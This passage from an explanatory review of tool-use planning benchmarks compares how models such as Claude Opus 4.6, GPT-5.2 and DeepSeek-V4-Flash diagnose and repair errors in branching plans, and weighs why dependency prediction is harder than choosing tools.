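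Each answer gets marks for the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the quality of the repair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 13 of the 15 criteria, and it gave the same mark as human annotators 81% of the time. Using GPT-4o as the judge hardly changed the results.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average scores, 69.2 out of 100 on the easier cases and 66.9 on the harder ones. GPT-5.2 scored 60.2 and 59.2, and GPT-4o mini scored 42.0 and 36.9. The share of tasks the models eventually completed varied far less, from 89% to 95%. Most models could finish a branching task after an error, but they often took unnecessary steps or changed parts of the plan that were already correct.

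Guan and colleagues also broke the results down by type of error for two models. These are the averages for three groups of errors in the easier cases:

| Type of error | GPT-4o mini, diagnosis | GPT-4o mini, repair | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, diagnosis | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies and parallelism | 37 | 26 | 73 | 54 |
| Inputs | 55 | 32 | 82 | 54 |
| Choosing and running tools | 40 | 24 | 73 | 55 |

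Both models were worse at diagnosing errors in dependencies than errors in inputs. Dependencies may be harder for models, or errors in them may just be less visible. A tool often rejects a wrong input with an error message, while a plan with an unnecessary wait runs normally. Both models scored lowest on diagnosing redundant calls, which also cause no visible failure and can occur in any chain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well at repairing plans with dependency errors and plans with input errors.

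The main results of *ParaRecover* include no matching set of chains, so they can't show whether branching made recovery harder. PeakBench, described in the previous section, also tests models from 2026. Some of them still make many mistakes in finding dependencies, but its scores don't isolate the effect of task shape either.

### Weighing the explanations

The output format probably explains part of the drop in OpenCATP, because the format changed along with the shape of the plan. In TaskBench, the format stayed the same and the drop disappeared on two of the three tool sets. Format also matters less for newer models. In *ParaRecover*, 10% of the graphs from Qwen3-8B were invalid in the easier cases, and Guan and colleagues reduced this to 6% through training. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's 42% to 75%, since the two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in what they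 count as invalid. But even a small recent model can usually write a branching plan that a program can read.

The number of tools has the best-documented effect on difficulty, in chains as well as branching plans. It can't explain all of OpenCATP's results, because GPT-4 did as well on the non-sequential tasks with text output as on the sequential ones, even though its plans for those non-sequential tasks were more expensive. It remains a possible explanation for any benchmark that doesn't report the sizes of its chains and branching plans separately.

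Working out dependencies from a request is hard for models. On TaskBench, models were generally much better at choosing tools than at predicting the dependencies (edges) between them, and on WorFBench, GPT-4 lost about 25 points on edges even when it had the correct steps. But this difficulty affects chains too. On TaskBench's Hugging Face tools, GPT-4's edge F1 was only about 56 for both chains and non-sequential tasks.

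This weakness may be harder to see on a chain. Requests usually mention a chain's steps in the order they have to run, so a model can often get the dependencies right by following the text. On a branching task, following the text in this way produces false dependencies. A benchmark could test for this by mentioning a chain's steps in a different order, for example "I need a German caption for this photo, but please sharpen it first." If scores on chains then fell to the level of scores on branching plans, it would mean the models had been relying on the order in which the steps were mentioned.

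Faulty references are the most likely explanation for the daily-life results, where a model can't predict which arrows the sampler drew. They could also cause smaller gaps elsewhere. A chain needs one order that works, but a reference with branches must also show correctly which calls are independent, which is hard to check. The TaskBench audit by Shen and colleagues doesn't show whether errors were more common in DAGs. If they were, the equal scores on the other two tool sets would slightly underestimate how well models handle branching.
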